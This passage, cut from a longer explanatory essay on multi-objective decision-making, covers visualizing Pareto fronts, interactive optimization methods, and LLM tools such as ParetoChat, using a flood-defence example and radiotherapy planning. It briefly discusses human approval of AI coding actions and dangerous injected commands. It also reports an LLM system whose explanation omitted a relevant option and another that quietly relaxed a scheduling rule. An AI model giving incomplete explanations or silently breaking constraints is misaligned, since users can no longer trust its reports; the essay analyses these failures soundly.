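The figures do not show why the rates differ. Most single actions are probably routine, while a plan contains more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan may also be the normal way to ask for changes. Or people may read plans more carefully because plans come up less often, which is roughly Anthropic's interpretation. But a rejection rate can't show whether people rejected the right plans. Anthropic also published these figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

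Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that measured mistakes directly. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers saw one request replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. Even so, a person who has approved dozens of harmless requests is probably not giving the next one much thought. A council might do the same if its engineers asked it to vote on every pump and pipe.

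For important decisions, it is therefore better to ask for approval rarely and to show at least one serious alternative each time. The alternative also gives members another way to object, since someone who thinks B protects too few homes can vote for C instead of rejecting flood protection altogether.

### Recommending without hiding the priorities

A council that pays engineers for their judgement may reasonably want a recommendation. The difficulty with "B (Recommended)" is that it doesn't tell members which priorities it assumes. With cost and time weighted equally, the label could say more:

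- B, if you care about homes, cost and time equally.
- C, if homes matter more to you than cost and time together.
- D, if homes matter three times as much to you as cost and time together.

Members can then disagree with the priorities without challenging the engineering. If the engineers prefer B for a reason that isn't in the table, such as doubts about the ground under C's wall, they should state that reason separately.

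The presenter can also withhold the recommendation until each member has noted a first choice. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec cite research by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people used AI suggestions more critically when the suggestions were delayed or had to be requested. A member who picked C and then learns that the engineers recommend B has a specific question to ask them. If she had seen the label first, she might never have looked closely at C.

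## Drawing tradeoffs among many objectives

A chart may help a council member who doubts the engineers' recommendation compare the plans herself. If the plans differed only in cost and homes protected, one plot could show every tradeoff, with cost along the bottom, homes up the side and a dot for each plan. From left to right, the undominated plans are A, F, B, C and D, and each protects more homes than the one before it. This pattern always holds with two objectives because, as *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (2022) points out, sorting undominated plans from best to worst on one objective sorts them from worst to best on the other. She can therefore explore the front by moving along a single chain of plans.

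With a third attribute, sorting the plans by one attribute no longer sorts them by the others. F costs less than B but takes a year longer, while A is both the cheapest plan and the fastest. The front of a large problem with three attributes is usually a surface, which is hard to read on a flat screen because a dot's position doesn't show its depth. With four or more attributes, an ordinary plot doesn't have enough axes.

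### Why so few plans are dominated

Extra attributes also leave more plans to draw, because one plan is less likely to dominate another. If two random plans have independent attributes and no ties, the plan that is better on the first attribute has a one-in-two chance of being better on each of the others. With $m$ attributes, the probability that one plan dominates the other is therefore $1/2^{m-1}$, which is 50% with two attributes, 25% with three and 0.2% with ten.

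For a larger set, sort the plans from best to worst on one attribute. Only the $k-1$ plans before the $k$th plan can dominate it, and they do so only if one of them also beats it on all the other attributes. The average number of undominated plans among $n$ is then

$$N_m(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{N_{m-1}(k)}{k}, \qquad N_1(k) = 1.$$

| Attributes | Undominated share of 10 random plans | Undominated share of 100 random plans |
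|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 5% |
| 3 | 51% | 14% |
| 4 | 69% | 28% |
| 6 | 89% | 59% |
| 10 | 99% | 94% |

Simulations in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) gave very similar shares for sets of ten. In the test problems with 1,024 possible solutions, fewer than 5% were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven and over 99% with 20.

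The share of undominated plans rises further when attributes conflict. The formula gives 62% for six random plans with three attributes, but five of the six flood plans are undominated, because protecting more homes takes money and time. If the engineers added "graves moved" to the flood table, the sixth plan, E, would be undominated again.

### Tables, bars and heatmaps

A table is the best display for looking up a number. *A Multi-task Comparative Study on Scatter Plots and Parallel Coordinates Plots* found that people did this better with tables than with scatter plots or parallel coordinates (described below), although parallel coordinates generally worked better for three other tasks. But patterns are hard to see in a long table, and with 50 rows of numbers, a member might never notice that the cheap plans are also the quick ones.

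Adding a bar to each cell makes the differences easier to see. LineUp, a ranking tool, also multiplies each bar's length by the attribute's weight and stacks the bars in each row. For the member who gives homes a weight of 0.6, C's row would have 0.10 for cost, 0.50 for homes and 0.08 for time, a total of 0.68. She can widen a column to increase its weight and watch the order of the plans change. The stacked bars show why a plan ranks where it does, but the exact order can make a tiny lead look decisive. Parallel bargrams, which *Impacts of Visualizations on Decoy Effects* also describes, avoid weights by sorting every attribute separately. The figures for one plan are then in different places, so the software has to highlight them together.

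A heatmap replaces each number with a coloured cell, which lets hundreds of plans fit on one screen. The order of the rows and columns matters a great deal because moving related ones together turns scattered cells into a visible block, as *A visual analytics approach for understanding biclustering results from microarray data* shows in gene research. But a reader can't tell from two shades of blue whether plans differ by 100 homes or 150.

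The colours should also show how good a value is in every column. If dark means "a large number" instead, a dark cell is good for homes and bad for cost. An eye-tracking study, *Qualitatively Coherent Representation Makes Decision-Making Easier with Binary-Colored Multi-Attribute Tables*, supports using the same colour for good values throughout, though its tables used only two colours.

### Plots of two attributes at a time

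A scatterplot matrix has a small plot for every pair of attributes. With $m$ attributes it needs $(m^2-m)/2$ plots, which is three for the flood plans, 15 for six attributes and 45 for ten. It shows clearly which attributes conflict, but each plan appears as a separate dot in every plot, and the reader has to match the dots up.

Single plots can also mislead. In the plot of cost against time, A beats every other plan, so the rest look pointless. In the plot of homes against time, B beats F. Conversely, *Data-Driven Multi-Objective Optimization of Large-Diameter Si Floating-Zone Crystal Growth* (2025), a study of silicon manufacturing, warns that a solution on the front for one pair of objectives may do badly on another.

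Alexander Lotov's *interactive decision maps* show a third attribute by drawing several fronts on one plot. For the flood plans, one line would show how many homes each budget can protect within two years, and other lines would show the same for four and six years. With 50 million, the council can protect 700 homes within two years or 900 within four, so the gap between those lines shows that waiting two more years would protect 200 more homes. Users can set limits on further attributes with sliders. The maps clearly show how a limit on one attribute changes the tradeoff between two others. However, they show what is achievable instead of comparing complete plans, and a council member who moves a slider has to remember the previous picture.

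### The flood plans as parallel coordinates

*Parallel coordinates* draw the attributes as side-by-side vertical axes and each plan as a line across them. Suppose the axes are cost, homes and time, in that order, with the best value at the top of each. A starts at the top, drops to the bottom for homes and returns to the top, making a V. B makes a shallower V. D makes an upside-down V, rising from the bottom to the top for homes and falling back. C has a gentler peak. E has almost the same shape as C but is lower on every axis, which shows that C dominates E.

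When two lines cross between neighbouring axes, each plan is better on one of the two attributes. The lines for B and C cross twice, because B is cheaper and faster but C protects more homes. The six plans make 15 pairs of lines. Fourteen pairs cross between cost and homes and 13 cross between homes and time, so the chart looks full of conflicts.

Moving the cost axis between homes and time changes that impression. Only one pair of lines, B and F, crosses between cost and time, so a member can now see that cheaper plans are generally faster too. This was harder to see in the first order, which kept those two axes apart. With six attributes, only five of the 15 pairs of axes can be neighbours at once, so people should be able to reorder the axes by dragging them. Blumenschein (2020), in *Pattern Driven Design of Visualizations for High Dimensional Data*, reported that nobody had tested the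 effect of axis order in these charts, and ran a study to test it.

The direction of each axis matters as much. If the presenter puts 80 million at the top of the cost axis instead of the bottom, the number of crossings between cost and homes drops from 14 to one. The lines then run almost side by side, which normally means that two attributes improve together, but here adding homes still costs more money.

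How to scale the axes is a less obvious choice. Software often stretches every axis from the worst value shown to the best, so differences of 60 million, 600 homes and five years all get the same height. This looks like giving the attributes equal weights. It also puts A at the bottom of the homes axis, as if it protected no homes, although A would be 40% of the way up a scale from 0 to 1,000. Deleting D would move C from halfway up the cost axis to a seventh of the way up, although C would still cost 50 million. The presenter should print the values on the axes and keep the scales fixed when adding or removing plans.

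Lines can also suggest plans that don't exist. Miettinen (2014), in *Survey of Methods to Visualize Alternatives in Multiple Criteria Decision Making Problems*, warns against displays that add unintended information. A curve joining B and C in the plot of cost against homes implies a plan that protects 800 homes for 42.5 million, but the engineers have no such plan. In parallel coordinates, the part of a line between two axes has no meaning. Separate plans are better drawn as dots in a scatterplot, with a continuous curve only where people could build the plans in between.

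The main practical problem with parallel coordinates is clutter. *Visualisation with treemaps and sunbursts in many-objective optimisation* includes an example with 50 solutions whose lines are mostly indistinguishable. Fading most of the lines and colouring a few helps, but it lets whoever chooses the coloured lines decide which plans people notice.

### Radar charts and projections

A radar chart arranges the axes like the spokes of a wheel, so each plan becomes a closed shape. People can recognise a few shapes quickly, but they may assume a larger area means a better plan. On the rescaled values, B's shape is about 45% larger than C's, even though C is better for the member who cares most about homes. D protects every home, but its shape has no area because D is worst on cost and time.

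With four or more attributes, the area also depends on the order of the spokes. If a plan is best on two of four attributes and worst on the others, its shape is a triangle when those two attributes are on neighbouring spokes and a line with no area when they are on opposite spokes.

Projections reduce each plan to one dot, however many attributes it has. RadViz, for example, places an anchor for each attribute around a circle, and each anchor attracts plans that do well on it. If $a_i$ is the location of anchor $i$ and $v_i(x)$ is the plan's rescaled value, the dot's position is

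$$\frac{\sum_i v_i(x)\, a_i}{\sum_i v_i(x)}.$$

When the anchors are evenly spaced, a plan that scores 0.8 on every attribute is drawn at the exact centre, and so is one that scores 0.2 on every attribute, even though the first plan dominates the second.

A *self-organizing map* instead fits a grid to the data so that similar plans fall into the same cell or neighbouring ones. This helps find groups among thousands of plans, but a cell's position doesn't show what its plans cost. *From Information to Choice* (Oral, Chawla and colleagues, 2023), a review of decision-focused visualization tools, reports that decision-makers dislike projections even for complex Pareto problems because they can't read a plan's values directly from the picture. A projection may help an analyst sort 500 plans into groups, but a council would still need a table of the plans it is voting on.

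### Which display helps people choose?

The most relevant experiment for a council is in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2018). Participants chose holiday packages using parallel coordinates, scatterplot matrices and tabular displays, after training and simple tasks to make sure they understood each one. The three displays performed similarly on most measures. Tables had a slight advantage, mainly because people decided faster with them, and the researchers suggest using time to break ties when accuracy is similar.

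An accurate choice is hard to define. Dimara and colleagues checked whether each choice was consistent with the participant's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how important each attribute was. But a rating of 8 for cost means little unless the person knows whether the options differ by £10 or £1,000. The researchers acknowledge that people may not express their preferences perfectly and call for more sensitive measures. The lack of a clear difference between the displays is therefore weak evidence that they are equally good.

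*Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice* (Cibulski, 2024) describes preferences as forming gradually during the choice itself, which raises a deeper objection to the measure. Suppose a member rates speed as very important, then sees in a chart that two more years would protect 200 more homes, and picks C. Her choice would count as inconsistent, though the chart may have helped her work out what she wanted.

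A later online experiment dealt with the first problem by using swing weighting, in which people compare the actual ranges of the attributes. The researchers analysed the choices of 133 people who picked from 50 hotels with five attributes. They scored each choice by dividing the value of the chosen hotel by the value of the best hotel for that person. Average scores were about 0.62 to 0.66 in most versions, but rose to nearly 0.80 when parallel coordinates showed the person's most important attribute in blue, an improvement of 0.135 over the plain version. Colour made no noticeable difference in scatterplot matrices, and enlarging the attribute made no noticeable difference in either display.

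People also chose better overall with parallel coordinates than with scatterplot matrices, but everyone used parallel coordinates for hotels in Berlin and scatterplot matrices for hotels in London, so the hotels may explain some of the difference. The scores are also hard to compare across problems because they aren't adjusted for what a random choice would score. Someone who picked a flood plan at random would score about 0.80 on average for the member who gives homes a weight of 0.6.

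*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared scatterplot matrices, parallel coordinates, heatmaps and radar charts. Heatmaps were faster to use, but no chart was clearly more accurate. The results also suggested a limit on how many attributes people considered, so people may not use all 20 attributes even if a chart can show them. People who often used charts did better, which is a reason to let a council practice with them before it votes.

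Researchers could also ask people about the tradeoffs instead of scoring their choices. *Evaluating Multivariate Visualizations as Multi-objective Decision Aids* does this, using people's understanding of the tradeoffs as a proxy for sensible decisions. Researchers then don't have to guess what each person wants, but someone can understand every tradeoff and still choose badly.

Dimara and Stasko (2022), in *A Critical Reflection on Visualization Research*, found that researchers had not evaluated visualization tools by how well they support decisions, and Oral and colleagues found few tools that let people express their preferences. *Preference-Optimal Multi-Metric Weighting for Parallel Coordinate Plots* (2025) presents a newer method that does use preferences, colouring the lines according to the tradeoff a person selects. The paper demonstrates the method on simulations of evacuation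 guidance, which doesn't show whether people would choose better with it.

These results support using a plain table with bars for six flood plans. A parallel coordinates plot or heatmap becomes more useful when there are too many rows to read, preferably with the table beside it.

### What filters hide

Interactive charts usually let people select a range on an axis. *Brushing* highlights the plans in that range, while *filtering* removes the plans outside it. Filters work like the cutoffs in an elimination heuristic, but they are so quick and leave the chart so tidy that people may not notice what they have given up.

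Suppose a member keeps only the better half of each axis, which sets limits of 50 million, 700 homes and three and a half years. Only plan B is left, so it looks like the winner. But if she gives homes a weight of 0.6, plan C is better for her, and the time limit removed it for being six months too slow.

Setting a limit on each attribute hides more plans as the number of attributes grows. Suppose a decision-maker has 500 plans with ten unrelated attributes and hides the worst fifth on each attribute. Only about 54 plans (11%) remain, even though no single limit seemed strict.

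In pilot tests for the hotel experiment, most participants used the filters to make the whole decision, tightening the limits until one hotel was left, so the researchers removed the filters. Deciding this way isn't necessarily worse than looking at everything at once. *Does inducing choice procedures make individuals better off* reports that people did better when encouraged to search by characteristics instead of considering each option as a whole. A filter can be a sensible way to start on a long list if people can see what it removes.

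The software can fade the rejected plans instead of deleting them. *Decision Making with Ease*, by Riehmann, Opolka and Froehlich, describes the Product Explorer, a parallel-coordinates tool that keeps all the products visible while shoppers narrow their choice. A planning tool could also report near misses as the member moves a slider. In the flood example, the near misses are plans A, C and F, each of which fails only one limit. If no plan passes every limit, the member can loosen a limit or ask the software to compute a new plan.

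## Searching the Pareto front step by step

A council member who asks the software to compute a new plan is directing a search rather than choosing from a finished list. In *interactive multi-objective optimization*, the system shows her a plan, she says what should change, and a *solver* (a program that finds the best plan under a given formula and limits) returns another. This continues until she accepts one.

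She could instead fix the weights beforehand and run the solver once. But then she has to weigh homes against years before she has seen a plan, and Ceyhan points out that getting the weights right can itself take many computationally demanding runs. She could also compute the whole front first, but in Ceyhan's test problems it had 162 plans on average with two objectives and 4,928 in a set with three. An interactive method computes only the plans she asks for. Miettinen (1998), in *Interactive Methods*, adds that the person doesn't need to know her overall preferences at the start, because she learns about the problem as she goes. But she sees only a small part of the front, and which part depends on where she starts and how the system interprets her requests.

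### Plans that no weights can reach

A solver needs a single number to maximize or minimize, so every interactive method uses a *scalarizing function*, a formula that turns several objectives into one number. The weighted sum is the simplest, but it misses some plans, as it missed F earlier. A hypothetical mix of two parts A and one part B shows why.

| | Cost (millions) | Homes protected | Years to finish |
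|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts A, one part B | 25 | 500 | 1.3 |
| F | 30 | 500 | 3 |

The mix is cheaper and faster than F and protects as many homes, so it scores higher under any positive weights. Nobody can build it, but its score is an average of two real scores:

$$S(\text{mix}) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,S(A) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,S(B) > S(F).$$

The average of two numbers can't be higher than both, so A or B must also beat F. Undominated plans that no weighted sum ranks first are called *unsupported*. They occur when the plans are separate, as they are here. If the town could build any blend of two plans, it could build the mix, which would dominate F.

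Other scalarizing functions can reach F. The *epsilon-constraint method* optimizes one objective and sets limits on the others. If the solver maximizes the number of homes protected with a cost limit of 30 million, it returns F, because A is the only other plan within the limit and protects 100 fewer.

### Setting targets

In the *reference-point method*, the person sets a target level for each objective instead of a weight. Andrzej Wierzbicki (1979) reports in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization* that any point can serve as the reference point, so the targets need not be achievable together. He and others developed the method from about 1980 at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, initially for environmental models.

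With every objective again turned round so that higher is better, let $t_i$ be the target on objective $i$, $z_i(x)$ the value of plan $x$, and $r_i$ the range between the worst and best values. The solver then minimizes

$$\max_i \frac{t_i - z_i(x)}{r_i} \;+\; \rho \sum_i \frac{t_i - z_i(x)}{r_i}.$$

This is Wierzbicki's *achievement scalarizing function*. The first term is the plan's largest shortfall from the targets, with each shortfall weighted by $1/r_i$. The second is a small correction, with $\rho$ around 0.001.

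Suppose a member asks for 40 million, 850 homes and three years. Negative numbers in the table mean that a plan beats the target.

| Plan | Cost | Homes | Time | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.33 | 0.75 | −0.40 | 0.75 |
| B | −0.08 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.17 | −0.08 | 0.20 | **0.20** |
| D | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| E | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| F | −0.17 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

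The solver returns C, which exceeds her cost target by 10 million and her time target by a year. If she decides the delay matters more than she thought and tightens the time target to two years, C's largest shortfall rises to 0.40 while B's stays at 0.25, so the solver returns B. She now knows finishing two years sooner means protecting 200 fewer homes. She can accept B or change the targets again.

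C exceeded her spending target by 10 million, which the method allows. If the council can't spend more than 40 million, she should set that as a constraint. The method also still assumes rates of exchange between the objectives. Because it divides by the ranges, these are the same rates that equal weights imply.

Minimizing the distance to the targets can return a dominated plan. If the targets are 55 million, 850 homes and five years, E matches them exactly, so its distance is zero. The achievement function returns C instead, because C beats all three. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, calls this "coming close or better". He compares the program to perfect staff who keep improving on the boss's targets after reaching them, whereas ordinary staff would stop. E might still be better for the town, because it goes round the cemetery,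 which the targets don't cover.

The correcting term prevents a similar mistake. Suppose the engineers find a way to build C for 45 million. With the original targets, both versions of C have a largest shortfall of 0.20 because both take four years, so without the correcting term the solver could return the more expensive one.

If the correction is too large, the function starts to behave like a weighted sum. With targets of 30 million, 500 homes and three years, F matches the targets exactly and B's largest shortfall is 0.08, so the solver returns F. But B is so much better on homes and time that the solver would return it instead if $\rho$ were above about 0.19. Wierzbicki accepts a mild version of this effect, because decision-makers usually don't mind losing a little on one objective to gain a lot on another.

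He also argues that the program should take the user's targets as instructions and let her change them whenever she likes, rather than try to work out her preferences.

### Other ways to direct the search

In *NIMBUS*, which Miettinen and Mäkelä developed, the person responds to a plan instead of naming targets from scratch. She chooses one of five options for each objective: improve it, improve it up to a stated level, keep it, let it worsen to a stated limit, or let it change freely. She must ask for at least one objective to improve and allow at least one to worsen, a rule that *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) states formally.

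Suppose she is looking at C. She wants it finished sooner, doesn't want to pay more, and would accept as few as 650 homes. Only B meets all these conditions. If she would accept no fewer than 800 homes, no other plan qualifies and she gets C back, so she learns that she has to give up more. *Synchronous approach in interactive multiobjective optimization* describes the 2006 version of the method, which runs the same answers through several scalarizing functions. In large problems, this can return several plans to compare, which shows that her answers don't determine a single plan.

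Every move along the front makes at least one objective worse. In *NAUTILUS method*, Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues (2010) were concerned that people react more strongly to losses than to gains, and that what they have already seen affects what they hope for. Their method starts from the *nadir point*, which combines the worst value of each objective found on the front. For the flood plans, this is an imaginary plan that costs 80 million, protects 400 homes and takes six years. Each step from there improves every objective, and only the last step reaches the front.

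Suppose the member plans three steps and first wants equal improvement in all the objectives, relative to their ranges. B fits this best, so the solver moves a third of the way to B, reaching 65 million, 500 homes and 4.7 years. She then asks for eight times as much improvement in homes as in each other objective. C now fits best, so the second step goes halfway to C and the third reaches it.

She never had to accept a loss, but she still gave up options. After the first step, she could no longer reach A, because it protects only 400 homes, or D, because it costs 80 million. The method can show her the ranges still available at each step, and she needs to watch them because the current point always looks better than the one before.

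*Navigation methods* let the person move continuously along the front. In Pareto Race (Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius, 1988), she steers as if driving, using keys to turn towards an objective, speed up or brake, while bars show the changing values. If the engineers could vary the height of a wall by small amounts, she could watch homes and cost rise together and stop where the next few homes seemed too expensive. This doesn't work with six separate plans, because there are no plans between them to move through. *Interactive Nonconvex Pareto Navigator for Multiobjective Optimization* (Hartikainen and Miettinen) extends navigation to fronts with unsupported plans. *NAUTILUS Navigator* (Ruiz, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) combines navigation with the NAUTILUS idea, so that all the objectives improve as the person moves.

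Other methods only require her to say which of two plans she prefers. The Zionts–Wallenius method, from 1976, assumes that she has a weighted sum in mind and uses each answer to rule out weights. If she prefers C to B, then

$$w_{\text{homes}} > 0.75\,w_{\text{cost}} + 1.2\,w_{\text{time}}.$$

Any weights that satisfy this also put C above A. If she then prefers C to D, the search can stop after two answers, without her giving any numbers, because E is dominated and F can't win under any weights.

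This efficiency depends on assuming a weighted sum. The council with 30 million to spend and 500 homes to protect prefers F to both A and B. No positive weights fit both preferences, so a program that makes this assumption would have to treat one of them as a mistake. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) instead uses a person's stated preferences to estimate the settings of an achievement function, which can rank F first.

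| Method | What the person provides | What the method assumes | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | A target for each objective | She can name meaningful levels | She accepts a plan |
| NIMBUS | What to improve, keep or relax | She will give something up | She no longer wants a change |
| NAUTILUS | How to share out the improvement | She prefers to see only gains | It reaches the front |
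| Pareto Race | A direction and speed | The front is continuous and the solver fast | No direction looks better |
| Zionts–Wallenius | Which of two plans is better | Her preferences fit a weighted sum | The remaining weights favour one plan |

In the first four methods, she can stop at a poor plan because she doesn't know a better one exists. The last method has a firmer stopping rule, but that rule is only as reliable as the assumption behind it.

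### Making requests in ordinary language

Language models can take over translating a user's request into settings. In ParetoChat, which Ceyhan published in October 2026, the user types what she wants, a language model chooses a scalarizing function and its settings, and an ordinary solver finds the plan. The model then explains the result and asks for feedback. Here is how its main kinds of translation would work with the flood plans.

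| Request | Settings | Plan returned |
|---|---|---|
| "Find a good balance" | Weighted sum with equal weights | B |
| "Protect as many homes as possible, then save money" | Homes first, cost only to break ties | D |
| "As many homes as 30 million will buy" | Maximize homes, with a cost limit | F |
| "About 40 million, 850 homes and three years" | Achievement function with these targets | C |
| "Something priced between C and D" | Equal weights, cost between 50 and 80 million | E |

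The last request returns a dominated plan because the limits exclude C. Ceyhan acknowledges this risk and allows it so that users can ask for something "between" two earlier plans. ParetoChat doesn't check new plans for dominance automatically, though users can ask whether a better one exists.

A wrong explanation can be hard to notice. In Ceyhan's example conversation, a user is looking at a delivery plan that costs €9,000 and takes 36 minutes, and asks for a time of around 30 minutes. ParetoChat returns a plan that costs €25,000 and takes 34 minutes, and explains that it looked for a time as close as possible to 30. But another available plan took exactly 30 minutes and cost €100,000. The explanation left out that the solver had also considered cost, which was sensible because the user had first asked for balance. The user would probably have rejected the €100,000 plan, but the explanation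 gave her no reason to suspect that it existed.

ParetoChat changes only how the solver treats the existing objectives, so it can't add a rule that no wall may cross the cemetery. Other systems use the language model differently. According to Ceyhan's review, a tool by Lawless and colleagues lets people who are scheduling a meeting add requirements after seeing a proposal, while LILO turns free-form comments into pairwise preferences and learns from those. OptiGuide answers what-if questions about an existing supply-chain model.

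### A request the software misunderstood

Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat at Just Eat Takeaway, a food delivery company, on past problems of matching orders to couriers. The company's software could use only weighted sums or a strict order of priorities. In one city, with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user repeatedly asked for the shortest possible delivery delay. All times are total minutes.

| Request | Treatment of delivery delay | Delivery delay | Travel to pickups | Pickup delay |
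|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize delivery delay | Weight of 0.8 | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| Minimize it further, and what is the minimum? | Weight of 0.8 | 288 | 633 | 4 |
| The same request again | Weight of 0.9 | 285 | 668 | 4 |
| Use strict priorities | First priority | 285 | 668 | 10 |

The user wanted the shortest possible delay, but ParetoChat kept returning compromises until she asked for strict priorities by name. The mistake did little harm in this case, because using strict priorities didn't shorten the delay and even produced a dominated plan. The company's solver doesn't guarantee the best answer, so a shorter delay might be possible.

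The same mistake could matter more with the flood plans. If a program turns "protect as many homes as possible" into a weight of 0.7 on homes and 0.15 on each other objective, it returns plan C. The member might conclude that no plan can protect more than 900 homes, even though plan D protects all 1,000.

The translation was also inconsistent. In another city, "Now minimize delivery delay" led to strict priorities, but "Now minimize pickup duration" led to a weighted sum. A request for a plan between two others, whose pickup delays were four and five minutes, produced a plan with an eight-minute delay.

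Ceyhan recommends showing users the settings and letting them correct the system. This would help someone who knows that a weight of 0.8 isn't the same as a minimum. For everyone else, the reply should state in plain words whether the plan is the best possible on an objective or a compromise.

### Tests with simulated decision-makers

Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with the older methods using the simulated decision-maker mentioned earlier, a language model that could get a score for any plan it was shown. The model used each method on four kinds of test problem, with 30 runs per problem and up to 15 requests per run. The scores came from either a weighted sum or a nonlinear formula that penalized large shortfalls more heavily.

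| Method | Average plans inspected per run | Runs that found the best plan, weighted-sum scores | Runs that found the best plan, nonlinear scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIMBUS | 11 to 21 | 42 of 120 | 38 of 120 |
| Reference point | 9 to 25 | 47 of 120 | 56 of 120 |
| ParetoChat | 5 to 7 | 41 of 120 | 29 of 120 |

With weighted-sum scores, ParetoChat did nearly as well as the others after inspecting far fewer plans. It did worse with nonlinear scores, but its average loss was never more than 6.5% of the difference between the best and worst plans on the front.

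ParetoChat used fewer plans mostly because of how the test was designed. All three methods used a similar number of requests, but ParetoChat returned at most one plan per request, while the others could return several. When Ceyhan told the simulated decision-maker to continue for at least 15 rounds, ParetoChat found the best plan in nine of 30 runs on the three-objective problem, up from one. It was then about as good as the reference-point method on that problem, with 11 plans inspected instead of 18. On the four-objective problem, it improved only from five runs to seven, half the reference-point method's 14.

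Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, used simulated people to test how much conversation helps. Their 436 simulated principals, parents and officials wanted different start times for ten schools, which had 59,049 possible schedules. With a system built for the task, 65% got the best possible schedule for them, compared with 17% when they could send only one message. Telling them to share everything in that message raised the figure to only 26%.

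Part of this gain may come from having more attempts. The simulated people could check every schedule with a tool that showed whether it was the best possible, and the conversation stopped when it was. A real principal has no such tool and might stop too early or keep going after finding the best schedule.

The study also found errors that users couldn't detect. One version of the system, which wrote its own code to change the scheduling model, suggested leaving some schools without a start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the code then made a start time optional for one school. Drossman and colleagues' best system could make only four kinds of change, such as fixing a school's start time or limiting the average disruption, and none could break the rule that every school needs a start time. A general chatbot without these tools or instructions succeeded 31% of the time. With a newer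 language model, GPT-5, it reached 45%, against 63% for the purpose-built system, so the advantage may be even smaller with current models.

Simulated people make such comparisons easy to run and repeat, and they are good at exposing translation errors. But in both studies their values were fixed before the conversation began. The scoring tool also let them judge any plan exactly, whereas a real council member has to work out whether 200 homes are worth two years. A simulated member doesn't get bored after six plans, resent giving up something she has already seen, or worry about defending her vote. She also can't object to something missing from her scoring formula, so if it covers only cost, homes and time, she will approve C without asking about the cemetery.

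## What people do with Pareto tools

Some decision-makers already use software to explore a Pareto front in their work. In radiotherapy, more dose to a tumour usually means more dose to the healthy organs around it, so every treatment plan is a tradeoff, and a physician has to approve one for each patient. Traditionally, a *dosimetrist*, a specialist who draws up these plans, adjusts the weights on the objectives and reruns the solver until the result looks acceptable. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* that the physician often first sees the doses when asked to approve them, after the dosimetrist has settled many of the compromises. Software for exploring the Pareto front lets the physician make those compromises herself.

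### From a bank of plans to a treatment

The software starts by computing a bank of Pareto plans. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment plans*, describe a solver that computes $2n$ plans for $n$ objectives. These are $n$ plans that each optimize a single objective, one balanced plan, and $n-1$ others. The software that Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025) used in *Advantages and limitations of navigation-based multicriteria optimization* computes $3n+1$ plans, which is 46 for the 15 objectives they selected.

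The user then gets a slider for each objective. When she moves one, the software mixes the stored plans in new proportions. If $d_k$ is the dose that plan $k$ delivers at each point in the body and $\lambda_k$ is that plan's share of the mix, the new dose is

$$d = \sum_k \lambda_k\, d_k, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k \lambda_k = 1.$$

Suppose one plan gives the rectum an average of 30 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) and the bladder 50, while another gives them 50 and 30. An equal mix gives each organ 40. Unlike floodwalls, radiation doses add up, so the mix is a possible treatment. It may not be quite the best one at that point on the front, because the solver didn't optimize it directly. The screen updates immediately, and the user can lock a slider so that later moves don't undo her gains.

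The machine can't necessarily deliver the plan she stops at. Metal leaves shape each beam, so the software has to convert the ideal beam intensities into a series of leaf positions and recalculate the dose. In Howard and colleagues' study of ten patients with throat cancer, this changed average organ doses by at most 0.7 Gy and maximum doses by up to 1.8 Gy. These changes are small compared with the prescribed tumour dose of 65 Gy, but one of them pushed the dose to a patient's spinal canal over the safety limit, and the plan had to be redone. Müller and colleagues used a research version of their software that mixes plans already made of deliverable shapes, which reduces the difference between the chosen plan and the deliverable one.

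A more worrying problem is that the bank of plans can change from one run to the next. Howard and colleagues computed it ten times for the same patient with identical settings. After they locked in the spinal cord, brainstem and main tumour doses, the limit for the upper throat muscles was achievable in only seven of the ten banks. They suspect a random element in the solver. A physician who got one of the other three would reasonably conclude that no plan could meet the limit.

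### Faster planning, but not clearly better plans

Navigation saves a lot of planning time. Craft, Hong and colleagues tested it in *Improved planning time and plan quality through multicriteria optimization* (2011) on five patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and five with pancreatic cancer. Craft's *New Directions and Clinical Applications of Multicriteria Optimization* (2010), a conference abstract that apparently describes the same ten patients, reports a planning time of about 15 minutes, compared with two to three hours for the usual method. But every navigated plan used the same seven evenly spaced beams and a ready-made list of objectives, so these presets may explain part of the saving.

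Later studies found smaller but still large differences. Kierkels and colleagues had three novices plan treatment for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. The novices averaged 43 minutes, while experienced planners using conventional software had needed about 205. For stomach cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* (2024) reports a median active planning time of 37 minutes, compared with 91.

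Navigating doesn't necessarily save the physician time, because she takes over work from the dosimetrist. Müller and colleagues estimate that, with some practice, physicians took about seven minutes to navigate to a prostate plan, no less time than reviewing someone else's plan. For brain tumours, navigating took 15 minutes instead of 20 to 25. The times for the usual method come from interviews with staff and were not measured.

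It is less clear that navigation produces better plans. In several studies, physicians compared navigated plans with the plans the clinic had used, without knowing which was which.

| Study | Who navigated | Preferred the navigated plan | Preferred the clinic's plan | No preference |
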